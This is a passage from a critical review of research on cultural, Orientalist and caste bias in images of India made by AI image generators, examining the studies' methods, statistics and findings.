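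Unlike most of these studies, *GeoDiv* also compares generated images with real photographs. It applies the same measures to GeoDE, a collection of photographs contributed by people in many countries. Objects scored 0.60 for variety in the real photographs and 0.44 in the generated images, while backgrounds scored 0.42 and 0.31. The real photographs were also far more varied in maintenance, at 0.61. The low scores for generated images are therefore unlikely to come only from how the questions categorise what the images show.

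To check Gemini's ratings, the researchers asked people from 14 of the countries to rate a sample of the pictures. Gemini's ratings and theirs had a rank correlation of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. They could not find enough raters for Nigeria, so the check omits one of the three countries that looked poorest. A rank correlation also measures only how closely the two sets of ratings agree on the order of the pictures. If Gemini rated every picture of India half a point too low, the order of those pictures would stay the same, but India would look poorer than it should next to Japan.

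### Whether automatic scores agree with people

People agree fairly well on whether a house looks expensive, but much less on whether a picture suits a culture. This disagreement limits how closely any automatic score can match human judgement. Nayak and colleagues asked people in ten countries to judge pictures of social customs. They then compared those judgements with several automatic scores, using 3,637 pictures that had each been rated by three people.

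Among automatic measures of how well a picture matched its prompt, UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on human ratings, agreed most closely with the raters. Its correlation with them was 0.31, while the raters' correlation with each other was only 0.38. CLIPScore, the standard CLIP measure, did consistently worse. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o and explains its scores, reached 0.30, but its explanations had little in common with the raters' own. Four language models graded the overlap at 2.19 out of 5 on average.

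Nayak and colleagues compared the automatic scores only with raters' judgements of prompt match, image quality and overall merit, not with their flags for stereotypes. Raters flagged 10 to 16% of pictures as stereotyped, depending on the generator, compared with nearly 75% in the eight-country study of Gemini described earlier. The two studies differed in their prompts, instructions and the number of pictures shown. Nayak and colleagues showed raters one picture per prompt from each generator, which they acknowledge makes a repeated association hard to spot.

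The researchers did check whether other faults recur. They chose 20 prompts from India, Poland and China for which raters had already reported a cultural error, and examined four pictures for each. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures had the same error. For instance, all four pictures of visitors to a Hindu temple showed them wearing shoes. A single picture may therefore be enough to reveal a specific error like this.

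Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, used the same ratings to train a new automatic judge. Such a model is called a reward model, because developers can use its scores to reward a generator during training. Chang and Chen took pairs of pictures from the same prompt and trained a small vision-language model to give the higher score to the one that people had preferred. For scores *r*₁ (preferred) and *r*₂ (rejected), training reduces the penalty

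penalty = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In one pair, children play taiko drums at a Japanese festival, and a rater complained that the sticks in one picture don't hit the drums. The model gave the better picture 1.14 and the other 0.44. The difference of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 67% that people would prefer the first.

| Judge | Chose the picture people preferred | Correlation with human ratings |
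|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.08 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.41 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 0.43 |
| Chang and Chen's model | 83.5% | 0.53 |

CLIPScore did little better than guessing, as CLIP had in the 2023 survey on geographical representation. The vision-language models did much better, which is somewhat reassuring about *GeoDiv*'s reliance on Gemini and another reason to be cautious about CLIP similarity scores.

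The new model's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Chang and Chen removed about 9% of the pairs because people's ratings of the two pictures were too close, so the test contains only fairly clear cases. The roughly 500 pairs they kept for the final test came from the same ten countries and four generators as the training pairs, and the other judges were not trained on such pairs. Each prompt has up to four pictures, which make up to six pairs, and Chang and Chen do not say whether they kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same set. If they did not, some of the test pictures may also have been used in training.

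They suggest using the model to train generators but have not tried it. Its instructions favour authentic local objects and penalise generic stereotypes, but it scores one picture at a time. That is enough to catch a missing sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. But if a saree slightly raises the score of each picture of an Indian woman, sarees could replace other clothes in the trained generator's pictures. *DiverseGRPO* identified this risk in rewards of this kind.

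## Testing generators against Said's account of Orientalism, 2024 to 2025

Some researchers have asked whether generated pictures are Orientalist in Said's sense. This is harder than counting sarees or run-down houses, which doesn't require a theory of where they came from. Said set accuracy aside, so researchers who test a generator against his account have to decide what other evidence would count. One group interpreted a few pictures closely, while another gave each of nearly 400 pictures a single score.

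### How visual social semiotics works

In visual social semiotics, analysts treat a picture as a series of choices and ask what each one means to a viewer. Gunther Kress and Theo van Leeuwen set out the best-known version in *Reading Images*, first published in 1996. Given a generated picture of an elderly priest beside a river, an analyst might ask what the priest's age and the riverside setting mean to a viewer.

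The analyst first looks at what the priest is doing. The priest may be lighting a lamp, or he may be standing with his beads as an example of a type of person. Kress and van Leeuwen call the second kind of picture conceptual, a term that would also fit many of the photographs in *The People of India*.

The analyst then looks at how the picture relates the priest to the viewer. If the priest looks into the camera, he seems to want something from the viewer, which Kress and van Leeuwen call a demand. If he looks away, he is presented as an object to look at, which they call an offer. A close-up suggests intimacy and a long shot suggests distance, while a high camera angle makes the viewer seem more powerful than the priest. The analyst also considers composition, including what is largest or brightest, and whether the light and colour look like an ordinary photograph or a dream.

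The analyst then asks which older pictures these choices resemble and whom they serve. If the priest stands in a golden haze with no phone, plastic bottle or electric light, the analyst may conclude that the generator has put him in the past, as Fabian said anthropologists did to the people they studied. This last step, which applies the concept of Orientalism, is much harder for two analysts to check than the direction of the priest's gaze, on which they can easily check each other.

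### Nine prompts about India

*From Prompt to Prejudice* (Varghese and Rani, 2025) used this method to compare Midjourney with ChatGPT. Its nine prompts covered religious imagery, contemporary social life and power structures in India. The journal first received the paper in June 2025, so at least some of the images probably date from the first half of that year or earlier. In *A Time of Transition*, the journal's editors (Dholakia, Atik and colleagues, 2025) describe the paper as three case studies of Indian routines and ceremonies. They published it as a "Dialogue", separately from the issue's research article, and it is best judged as an argument with examples.

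Varghese and Rani found three patterns in the pictures from both systems. In one, which they call temporal displacement, the pictures show modern India but only within old categories. A hypothetical example would be a woman with a laptop sitting on the steps of a temple in bridal jewellery.

Another pattern, institutional validation, gives authority to formal institutions at the expense of communities. A generator might show Hindu worship led by a priest in a grand temple, but never the neighbours who look after a small shrine. This could well be a fault, but it isn't obviously an Orientalist one, because a generator could treat European Christianity the same way by showing only bishops in cathedrals.

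The remaining pattern is aesthetic transformation, which turns a practice into an attractive picture for a global market. Varghese and Rani thought Midjourney did this more through artistic styling, whereas ChatGPT's images presented Indian culture as if it had a fixed essence. They say images from both systems favoured Western expectations even when the prompts were culturally sensitive.

They attribute all this to training data that reflect centuries of colonial imagery. Nobody can establish that from the output alone, because the golden priest could equally come from an Indian tourism campaign.

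### What would count against the reading

Temporal displacement, as Varghese and Rani describe it, is difficult to refute. A picture of a wedding in Kerala can be read as placing India in the past if it shows no phones, and as acknowledging modernity but containing it if the guests are holding phones. The idea becomes testable if the analyst says beforehand what a picture without temporal displacement would look like, perhaps guests in their ordinary good clothes, under strip lighting, filming the couple.

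Pictures of people who are not Indian would also help. *Artificial intelligence and visual discourse* applies a related method to 171 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, made from the single word "dementia". Most of the people in them were old and light-skinned. The pictures repeated familiar ideas about the illness, such as loss and a "living death", and their visual features put emotional distance between the viewer and the person with dementia. Distance therefore can't by itself be a sign of Orientalism, because generators also create it in pictures of light-skinned people when older pictures of them did so.

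*Platform Vernaculars* (Varghese, 2025) provides a baseline for colour and light, although the paper doesn't use its results that way. Varghese made 306 pictures with Midjourney 6.0, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and Flux Pro, using prompts that named no place or culture, such as one for children chasing butterflies in a field. About 91% of the Midjourney pictures had dramatic lighting, and their colour saturation scored 4.5 out of 5. The choice of generator accounted for 54% of the variation in how the pictures looked. The golden light and strong colour in Midjourney's pictures of Indian ceremonies may therefore be part of its usual style.

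That changes the explanation for the picture, but the picture can still do harm, since a viewer who sees only the Indian ceremony will not know about the butterflies. A fairer test would prompt the same generator for a temple procession in Thrissur and an Easter procession in Seville, remove the captions, and mix in real photographs of both. Analysts who didn't know which pictures were generated could then record the gaze, distance, lighting and modern objects in each. If the generated pictures of Seville were as hazy as those of Thrissur and showed as few phones, the Orientalist reading would be in doubt.

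*Platform Vernaculars* also reports that 73% of the people in its pictures fitted a Western default, which agrees with the early audits. The short paper doesn't explain how Varghese classified a child in a field as Western. In a survey of 430 visual professionals, 73% said they dealt with such bias by naming a culture in the prompt. Naming a culture would remove the Western default, but it also produced sarees for the Indian focus groups.

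### Turning Orientalism into a score

In *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, Zhao and Liu (2025) avoided the problem of interpretation by fixing their categories in advance. They reasoned that an Orientalist generator would show Western countries through political and modern symbols, such as flags and parliaments, and other countries through cultural and traditional ones, such as ethnic dress and temples.

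The study's prompts, such as "women in China", combined 12 countries with 11 concepts: the country itself, people, women, men, the elderly, children, students, cities, architecture, festivals and cuisine. In September and October 2025, the study ran each prompt once through GPT-Image-1, Midjourney (version not stated) and Nano Banana, Google's image generator from that summer, producing 396 pictures. India therefore had 33 pictures, only three of them from the prompt about women.

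Four vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-32B, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then coded every picture for five things:

- *P*, the number of political symbols
- *C*, the number of cultural symbols
- *F*, the prominence of any national flag, from 0 (none) to 4 (the centre of the picture)
- *S*, whether the picture contains any sign of state sovereignty (1) or not (0)
- *M*, how modern the picture looks, from 1 (fully traditional) to 5 (fully modern)

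Two human experts checked 67 of the pictures, chosen because the four models had disagreed about them. The models' combined verdict agreed well with the experts', with an agreement score of 0.82 out of 1. The difficult pictures made this a demanding check, but it would have missed mistakes that all four models made, because the experts didn't examine the pictures on which the models largely agreed.

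Zhao and Liu combined the five codes into two indices and subtracted one from the other:

sovereignty = 0.4 × *F*/4 + 0.3 × *S* + 0.3 × *P*/*P*ₘₐₓ

exoticization = 0.4 × *C*/*C*ₘₐₓ + 0.3 × (1 − *M*/5) + 0.3 × (1 − *F*/4)

orientalism = sovereignty − exoticization

Here *P*ₘₐₓ and *C*ₘₐₓ are the highest counts found in any picture. Confusingly, a low score on the orientalism index means more Orientalism.

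A hypothetical picture of an Indian woman in a saree and a bindi in front of the Taj Mahal would be coded as having three cultural symbols and no political ones. If the models rate it 2 for modernity and the highest cultural count in the set is 12, its sovereignty is 0 and its exoticization is 0.4 × 3/12 + 0.3 × (1 − 2/5) + 0.3 = 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.58. The final score is −0.58, very near the average Zhao and Liu report for India. More than half of it comes from the lack of a political symbol such as a flag, and only 0.10 from the saree, the bindi and the Taj Mahal together.

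If the same woman, in the same saree, held a large Indian flag, the picture would score at least +0.42, above the average of +0.17 for pictures of the United States. The flag adds 0.4 to sovereignty and subtracts 0.3 from exoticization, which raises the final score by 0.7. Under the coding rules, a flag also counts as a sign of sovereignty, which adds another 0.3, and as a political symbol, which adds a little more.

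The zero point is also odd, because a picture of an accountant in a modern Mumbai office, with no flag and nothing traditional in view, scores −0.30. Zhao and Liu describe countries with negative scores as dominated by cultural exoticization, but a picture can get a negative score just because it has no flag.

### India, women and festivals

The table gives the main results. Its last column shows the exoticization index that Zhao and Liu report for each country, minus the part that depends on flags.

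| Country | Orientalism index | Flag prominence (0 to 4) | Cultural symbols per picture | Exoticization without flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.17 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 0.14 |
| United Kingdom | +0.02 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 0.21 |
| Australia | −0.24 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| Brazil | −0.38 | 0.60 | 3.08 | 0.26 |
| France | −0.44 | 0.32 | 3.73 | 0.24 |
| Russia | −0.45 | 0.33 | 3.89 | 0.28 |
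| South Korea | −0.48 | 0.16 | 3.43 | 0.24 |
| Germany | −0.49 | 0.20 | 3.55 | 0.26 |
| China | −0.56 | 0.02 | 4.21 | 0.27 |
| India | −0.57 | 0.04 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| Japan | −0.58 | 0.02 | 4.54 | 0.29 |
| Egypt | −0.64 | 0.00 | 4.67 | 0.34 |

India came third from the bottom, with almost no flags and more than four cultural symbols per picture. It scored nearly the same as Japan, which looked far richer than India in *GeoDiv*. Exoticism and poverty are evidently separate faults, since a generator can depict a country as both wealthy and quaint. Egypt, the only Arab country in the study and so the closest to Said's own cases, came last on every measure.

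Zhao and Liu conclude that Orientalism intensifies for women. Pictures of women in the seven non-Western countries averaged 3.90 cultural symbols, compared with 2.52 for men there and about 2.4 for Western women and men. But the degrees of freedom in their statistical test correspond to a sample of 264 pictures, and the study made only 72 for the prompts about women and men. Elsewhere they count 144 pictures for each concept when only 36 exist. Since 144 is four times 36, they may have counted each picture four times, once for each of the four coding models, which would make any difference look more certain than it is.

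The main results table seems to use the right number. It gives averages of 3.67 symbols for non-Western women and 2.54 for Western women, a difference that is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p is below 0.10). On the orientalism index, the gap between the West and the rest is 0.33 for women. It is wider for people in general (0.48), children (0.40) and students (0.38), and narrower for men (0.20). "Men are exoticised less" is therefore a more accurate description than "women are singled out".

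The counting method also complicates the comparison. The models count traditional clothing once per wearer, and bindis the same way, so three women in sarees and bindis count as six symbols and one such woman counts as two. A generator that tended to show women in groups and men alone would seem to exoticise women more.

The festival results are stronger. Pictures of non-Western festivals averaged 6.80 for cultural symbols and 2.25 for modernity, while pictures of Western ones averaged 4.38 and 3.45. The difference in the orientalism index holds after correcting for the inflated sample. With 36 pictures instead of 144, the test statistic falls from 11.6 to about 5.8, still far larger than chance would produce.

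The festival gap is less clear in meaning. Western festival pictures had an average of 3.13 political symbols, and non-Western ones had 0.18. The 15 Western festival pictures make up 9% of all the Western pictures but contain more than a third of their political symbols. Zhao and Liu take this as evidence that generators frame Western celebrations as civic events and Eastern ones as exotic spectacles. They may be right, but "festivals in the United States" may just produce the Fourth of July, when Americans do put out flags, and "festivals in India" may produce Holi. India also has flag-filled holidays, such as Republic Day. Prompting for Republic Day in India and Thanksgiving in the United States would separate the effect of the country from that of the kind of festival.

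Cities showed almost no difference, with averages of −0.46 for the West and −0.47 for the rest. The index would give a filthy modern street the same score as a spotless one, because it does not measure smog or rubbish. The result therefore does not contradict Rest of World, which found both in Midjourney's pictures of New Delhi.

### A new line around the United States and the United Kingdom

The paper's boldest claim is that the boundary between Orient and Occident has moved. Only the United States and the United Kingdom scored above zero, while France and Germany, which once produced much Orientalist scholarship, scored about the same as Russia and South Korea. Zhao and Liu call the new pattern English-language centrism and attribute it to English training data and the concentration of AI companies in the United States.

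Zhao and Liu say they found this dividing line after looking at the results. There are 66 ways to pick two countries out of 12, and they picked the two with the highest scores. Doing this with 12 random numbers will usually produce a "significant" gap between the top two and the other ten. Their measure, *t*, compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside each group. With 12 countries, *t* has to pass 2.23 to be significant at the usual level, and splitting off the top two of 12 random numbers typically gives nearly 3.

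The actual gap is much bigger than that, with *t* at 8.33 for political symbols and 9.45 for flags. Pictures of the United States and the United Kingdom do contain more flags, as Rest of World's hundred images of flag-draped Americans suggested in 2023. But it is hard to call this a difference in Orientalism, because Americans fly their flag outside houses and shops far more than Germans do, and souvenir makers put the Union Jack on many products. Zhao and Liu had no set of real photographs to show how many flags an accurate picture would contain.

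Language doesn't explain the line well either. Australia is English-speaking and scored −0.24, which Zhao and Liu attribute to its distance from the centre. Once the flags are removed, Australia scores lower for exoticization than the United Kingdom, and the three English-speaking countries score lowest of the 12. That would fit a theory about English better than the published result does, but the pattern was found after the fact and involves only three countries.

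The coding rules also contribute to the line. They classify Big Ben and the Statue of Liberty as political symbols, but the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal as cultural ones. There are reasons for this, since Big Ben is part of the parliament building and the Taj Mahal is a tomb, and the rules also count Tiananmen and the Arc de Triomphe as political. Still, a picture of Big Ben, London's most famous landmark, raises the British score, while a picture of the Taj Mahal, India's most famous landmark, lowers the Indian score.

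The instructions to the coding models were more lopsided than the rules. Their examples of political symbols included the US Capitol and the American flag. Their examples of cultural symbols were a Chinese lantern, an Indian bindi, a Japanese kimono, Middle Eastern calligraphy and an "African tribal pattern". Zhao and Liu had added examples like these because the models overlooked non-Western symbols in a pilot test. This was a sensible fix, but the instructions gave no Western examples of cultural symbols, such as cowboy hats, so the models started with roughly the division that the study was supposed to discover.

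### Numbers that conflict

Several of Zhao and Liu's published figures contradict each other. They give the West an average sovereignty index of 0.225, but they also report an average flag prominence of 1.03, which contributes 0.103 to the index, and signs of sovereignty in 64% of Western pictures, which contributes 0.192. Those two add up to 0.295, more than the reported index, before political symbols are counted. For the index to be correct, signs of sovereignty could have appeared in at most 41% of Western pictures. The same calculation for the other countries gives at most 11%, but the paper reports 23%.

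The modernity scores have a similar problem, which matters more because they are the only direct measure of whether a generator places a country in the past. The paper's text gives the West an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.67 elsewhere, but the results table gives the West 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to 3.12 out of 5. The lower figure is more plausible. Western women, men, cities and festivals all average between 3.1 and 3.5, so the other seven concepts would have to average about 4.6 for the text to be correct. The table implies a gap of less than half a point, which would not be statistically significant when the countries are compared. The trope of a country frozen in time therefore has weaker support here than the paper's discussion suggests, except in the pictures of festivals.

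The comparison of generators is also weak. Averaged over the five codes, GPT-Image-1 showed the smallest difference between the West and other regions, and Midjourney showed the largest. But GPT-Image-1 showed the largest difference on a simpler measure, the balance of political against cultural symbols. Zhao and Liu credit its better result on the five codes to OpenAI's work on bias. They also describe Nano Banana as an open-source model trained on more diverse data, but it is a closed Google product.

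The reported result for the main comparison, between five Western countries and seven others, is *t* = 2.18 and p = 0.023. With 12 countries, however, that *t* gives a two-sided p of about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Recalculating from the country scores in the table gives a *t* of 2.88 and a p of about 0.016 if both groups are assumed to have equal variance. But the Western scores range from +0.17 to −0.49, while the others lie fairly close together. Without the equal-variance assumption, *t* is 2.47 and p is about 0.06.

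### The difference without flags

Removing flags from the exoticization index makes the contrast between Western and other countries clearer. The remaining score, based only on cultural symbols and modernity, averages 0.20 for the five Western countries and 0.28 for the other seven. Only South Korea and Brazil score about as low as France and Germany. The test that allows for unequal variance now gives a p-value of about 0.02. The flags, which carry the most weight in the index, mostly obscured the older division between the West and the rest by separating the United States and the United Kingdom from France and Germany.

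The simple count of cultural symbols gives a similar result, with an average of 2.87 per picture for the West and 4.02 for the others, and its published p of 0.020 is correct. For India, the 33 pictures are reasonable evidence that three generators of late 2025 still filled pictures of the country with traditional dress, religious objects and old buildings, more than they did for any of the five Western countries. This finding concerns exoticism. Testing Said's larger claim, that such descriptions support one another and the power of those who make them, would require evidence about who publishes the pictures and what viewers come to believe.

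Even the claim about exoticism lacks a baseline, because the coding models would also count many cultural symbols in accurate photographs of India. Running them on 33 ordinary photographs from each country, taken by residents, would show how many of India's 4.34 symbols per picture the generators had added.

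## Caste, religion and region in generated images of India, 2024 to 2026

A single score for India, such as its 0.70 in the 13-country comparison, can't show whether a generator treats some Indians differently from others. The 2023 South Asian focus groups had already objected to pictures that portrayed Dalits as destitute and defined Muslims by worship. Later researchers kept the country fixed and varied the person's caste, religion, region or name.

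### How a picture can signal caste

Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, found mainly in South Asia. Hindu scripture describes four broad ranks: Brahmins (priests), Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors), Vaishyas (traders) and Shudras (labourers). Below them come Dalits, whom other castes treated as "untouchable", and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples. In practice there are thousands of local castes, and many Indian Muslims and Christians have them too. People usually marry within their caste and cannot change it. Castes are also traditionally tied to kinds of work, with jobs such as cleaning latrines left to Dalits. India made practising untouchability a crime in 1955, but discrimination continues.

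Pictures signal caste mostly through work, clothes and surroundings, because faces are a poor guide to it. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, cite an anthropologist's account of ceremonies in central India at which upper-caste guests sat on chairs within the host's premises and lower-caste people often sat outside. Many Indian viewers would recognise the caste distinction in a picture of that scene without a caption. Prompts can also indicate caste indirectly. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), a commentary on chatbots, lists surnames, places, colleges and occupations among the clues from which a model can infer caste.

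### Naming the caste in Stable Diffusion

Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 in January 2024 to make 100 pictures for each of 18 prompts. A typical prompt was "a front-facing image of a Dalit person from India", and half of the prompts added "at work". Ghosh compared each set with pictures from the equivalent prompt that named no caste, averaging the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings over all 10,000 pairs.

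| Group named in the prompt | Similarity to "a person from India" | Similarity when both are "at work" |
|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

When the prompt named an upper caste or no caste, about four in five pictures of people at work showed someone seated with a laptop, keyboard or notebook. None of the 400 pictures of workers from the other groups did; they showed people laying bricks, carrying wood or sweeping streets. Nobody in the 800 pictures of these groups, at work or not, wore a collared shirt.

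Ghosh accepts that most people from the oppressed castes live in rural areas, but objects to the lack of exceptions. The absence of office workers from the 400 pictures supports this objection, because a generator that put one in just 1 picture in 100 would produce 400 pictures without any only about 2% of the time (0.99⁴⁰⁰).

Ghosh concludes more broadly that Stable Diffusion depicts the ordinary Indian as upper-caste. Caste researchers call the underlying attitude "castelessness", because upper-caste people can pass as having no caste while everyone else remains marked by theirs. But a high score could also mean that the generator had learned little about a word such as "Vaishya", so the word had little effect on the image, as may have happened with "South Bombay". The backgrounds also complicate the conclusion. Workers of no stated caste were shown with offices behind them, while most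 upper-caste workers were shown in more rural settings, so naming an upper caste moved the images away from the default.

The paper argues that showing Indians as upper-caste by default misrepresents India because the last census found only 48% of the population to be upper-caste. The 2011 census can't have found this, since the only caste or tribal groups it counted separately were the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official categories that cover most Dalits and Adivasis. The comparison with jobs is sounder. By Ghosh's figures, white-collar workers make up at most about a tenth of the Indian workforce, yet they dominated the pictures of "a person from India, at work". In this case the generator made India look more modern than it is, but only when the prompt didn't mention a low caste.

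"A Dalit person" has the lowest score, 0.37. In 81% of those pictures the generator drew a crowd instead of one person, usually at what looked like a march. Blue, the colour of a party founded by the Dalit leader B. R. Ambedkar and still used by Dalit protesters, also appeared in 81%. A crowd has little in common with a portrait regardless of clothing, so the score is weaker evidence about dress or poverty than it seems. Captions are a more likely cause of the crowds than photographs of the 2024 election campaign, which Ghosh mentions as a possible source, because this model dates from 2022. A caption for a Dalit march would probably include the word "Dalit", while a caption for a Dalit at an ordinary job, like the one for the accountant in Mumbai, probably would not mention the person's group.

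Portraying Dalits as protesters is a less demeaning stereotype than portraying them as destitute. It reduces them to a grievance, but it shows them acting together for their own cause, and blue is a symbol they chose.

### Professors, surgeons and speakers

In their 2025 follow-up, Ghosh and colleagues extended the comparison to religion and region. According to the longer version of the paper, they generated the pictures between March and May 2025 with two models from 2023, Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3. For each prompt they made 25 pictures with Stable Diffusion and one with DALL-E 3, then printed one picture from each side of a comparison.

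| Subject | One picture | The other picture |
|---|---|---|
| College professor | Brahmin: in a classroom | Dalit: outdoors, with students on the ground |
| Person at a temple | Brahmin: inside | Dalit: outside |
| Surgeon | Hindu: surgical cap | Muslim: religious skullcap |
| Bowler in India's cricket team | Hindu: no skullcap | Muslim: skullcap |
| Speaker at a university | From Delhi: in an auditorium, with clothes of many colours | From Nagaland: apparently outdoors, with everyone in red |
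| Person at a conference | From Rajasthan: Western formal clothes | From Assam: cream shirt and red-patterned sweater vest |

Ghosh and colleagues chose the pictures they interpret. They call their interpretations subjective and invite readers to form their own. They don't say how many of the 25 Muslim surgeons wore skullcaps, so the pairs show that the generators could produce such contrasts, but not how often they did.

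The pictures of the surgeon and the bowler are the strongest evidence, because their headgear conflicts with what they are doing. Surgeons need a surgical cap, and Muslim bowlers have long played for India without skullcaps. The temple pictures are weaker evidence, since people of every caste spend time outside temples and generating the pictures again might have reversed the positions. If the contrast recurred, it would match a real form of exclusion, since some temples still turn Dalits away.

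The red clothes puzzled the researchers, who also found them on a shopkeeper from Meghalaya, another northeastern state. They considered whether the colour came from a stereotyped link with China, but they had no evidence for this and thought local dress was a more likely source. Many traditional Naga shawls are red and black. That could explain the colour, but a university audience in Nagaland would not normally wear matching red.

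### Sora and "a Dalit behavior"

India is OpenAI's second-largest market. In October 2025 *MIT Technology Review* published an investigation of caste bias in the company's models. The magazine's Italian edition carried it as Christopher's *OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (2025). Part of the investigation tested Sora, OpenAI's generator of videos and still images, with 20 prompts that paired each of five groups (Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit) with the words "person", "job", "house" and "behavior". The test produced 400 images and 200 videos.

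The prompt "a Brahmin job" always produced a light-skinned priest in white. "A Dalit job" produced only dark-skinned men in stained clothes, holding a broom or rubbish or standing in a manhole. "A Dalit house" produced a one-room thatched hut on bare earth, while "a Vaishya house" produced a two-storey house with a richly decorated front.

Some of this consistency comes from the prompt's wording. The phrase "a Dalit job" makes sense only within the system that assigns work by caste, and a Dalit may be a professor or a bus driver. Ghosh's prompt, "a Dalit person from India, at work", is fairer because it leaves the job open, but Stable Diffusion still produced only images of manual work.

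Sora's oddest result came from the prompt "a Dalit behavior". Three of the first ten images showed animals, either a dalmatian with its tongue out or a cat licking its paws. Ten more attempts produced four more dalmatians. Aditya Vashistha, a researcher at Cornell University, suggested that Sora might have learned from text that compares Dalits to animals. Sora may instead have misread an unfamiliar word in an unnatural phrase, since "Dalit" and "dalmatian" start with the same three letters, though that would not account for the cat. A picture of a dog is about equally insulting to a Dalit user under either explanation, but trying the same phrase with invented words such as "Dalin" would help to distinguish them.

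OpenAI did not answer Christopher's questions about the findings and pointed to its published material on how it trained and evaluated Sora.

### Sixteen names and no caste word

Most people who want a picture of an Indian teacher or shopkeeper won't type a caste, but they may type a name. Singh and colleagues therefore compiled 16 Indian names, some with upper-caste surnames, some with lower-caste surnames, some with surnames used by both groups, and some with no surname. A few of the names were Muslim or Christian. The researchers keep the names private because publishing them could expose real people to abuse.

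In December 2025 they gave these names to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google generator also known as Nano Banana. The prompts covered food, education, neighbourhood, migration to another country, worship and work. For each area, Gemini made one picture of every person alone and two of every possible pair, for example eating or studying together. A typical prompt for one person was "make a image of an Indian person named [name] in a locality". Sixteen names make 120 pairs, so each area has 16 + 2 × 120 = 256 pictures, and the six areas have 1,536.

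When asked to show a person in a locality, Gemini put a woman with an upper-caste name on a clean street with flowers and fruit stalls, smiling and doing nothing in particular. It showed a man with a lower-caste name in worn clothes on a dirty street, holding a broom, although the prompt mentioned neither caste nor work. It placed a Muslim with a lower-caste name in front of a meat shop in Old Delhi, and a Christian without a surname on the Kerala coast beside boats and a fishing net.

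The pairs show caste as a relation between people, which a set of portraits can't. In pictures of meals, the woman with the upper-caste name ate in her clean home, while a person with a lower-caste name ate in a village shack. The same woman shared a table with an upper-caste Muslim. In the printed examples where one of two people had to lead a prayer, the leader had an upper-caste name or no surname. When the prompt included a lower-caste name, other pictures of worship showed a small village or street shrine instead of a large temple.

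In one picture, a banner behind the man with the broom reads "Bhangi Colony". "Bhangi" is a name for a Dalit community whose traditional work is sanitation, and many Indians use it as a slur. Another picture has a misspelled board praising cleanliness. Hindu deities also appeared on the walls of homes, schools and workplaces that had no connection with worship.

The broom is the best evidence here because the prompt left the man's occupation open. The prompts partly shaped several other results. The sample prompts for meals required Gemini to assign each person a food that was *satvik*, *rajsic* or *tamasic*. These terms come from a Hindu classification that ranks food partly by purity, so the prompts already contained a hierarchy. Prompts that placed two people "in their respective locality" almost required two different places. Another prompt required Gemini to choose from a list of localities,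 but the paper does not include the list or identify which prompt produced the banner. If the list included a Bhangi Colony, the banner would be much less surprising.

The analysis has no counts either. The lead researcher wrote detailed notes on some of the pictures, and the team interpreted them together. The design was suited to counting, because each name appears in 186 pictures, six alone and 180 in pairs. Someone who couldn't see the names could have recorded every broom, laptop and mud wall to show whether the sweeper was typical.

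Counts would also make it easier to test Singh and colleagues' theory that Gemini ranks people by a Brahminical idea of what each body deserves, even when it can't identify a caste. In their examples, Gemini shows one person without a surname selling vegetables or fish and another studying in a good college classroom. They treat both as signs of the hierarchy. The examples give the theory little support, because it fits either result and random variation between pictures would produce the same mixture.

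There is better evidence from generated text that a model can infer caste from a surname. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate asked Gemini about a successful Indian entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble. Gemini described a Dalit woman who had founded a sustainable packaging company, although the name was the only clue to her caste. When the name was "Meena Sharma", which has an upper-caste surname, Gemini described the founder of a venture-backed health technology company. This is one example from a commentary, but it shows the kind of inference that the pictures of the sweeper would require.

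In early trials, Singh and colleagues also asked several models to "draw an Indian Balmiki caste person", naming a Dalit community associated with sanitation. Some models refused at first, then produced a picture and described it as "dignified" or "respectful". The researchers object that the models depict Brahmins as dignified without announcing it.

### What students in Karnataka and Punjab found

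For *Going PLACES*, local people chose the prompts and decided what was wrong with the pictures. Google DeepMind and its partners worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. At least 524 participants submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a picture they considered harmful. Students in Mangalore, in the southern state of Karnataka, contributed 7,536 of the pairs, and students in Phagwara, in the northern state of Punjab, contributed 6,886. A mixture of models generated 12 pictures for each prompt, with the models' names hidden. The paper lists model families such as Stable Diffusion and Imagen but no versions, so readers cannot tell from it how current the failures are.

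A participant from Karnataka reported that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. Another participant found that "South Indian street vendor" produced almost only dark-skinned people. "A religious Indian" and "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu images. In other submissions, models associated Kashmiris with violence, and a prompt about a boy studying high-school physics in Jharkhand, a state in eastern India, still produced a scene of poverty.

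In many submissions, the generator had failed to recognise the subject. The image of Yakshagana, a dance drama of coastal Karnataka with its own costumes and make-up, showed something closer to generic classical dance. The goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of a *veena*, a long-necked string instrument. Regional snacks such as *vada pav* appeared as burgers and chips. A prompt for Indian children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, but the participant had expected the child to touch the elder's feet.

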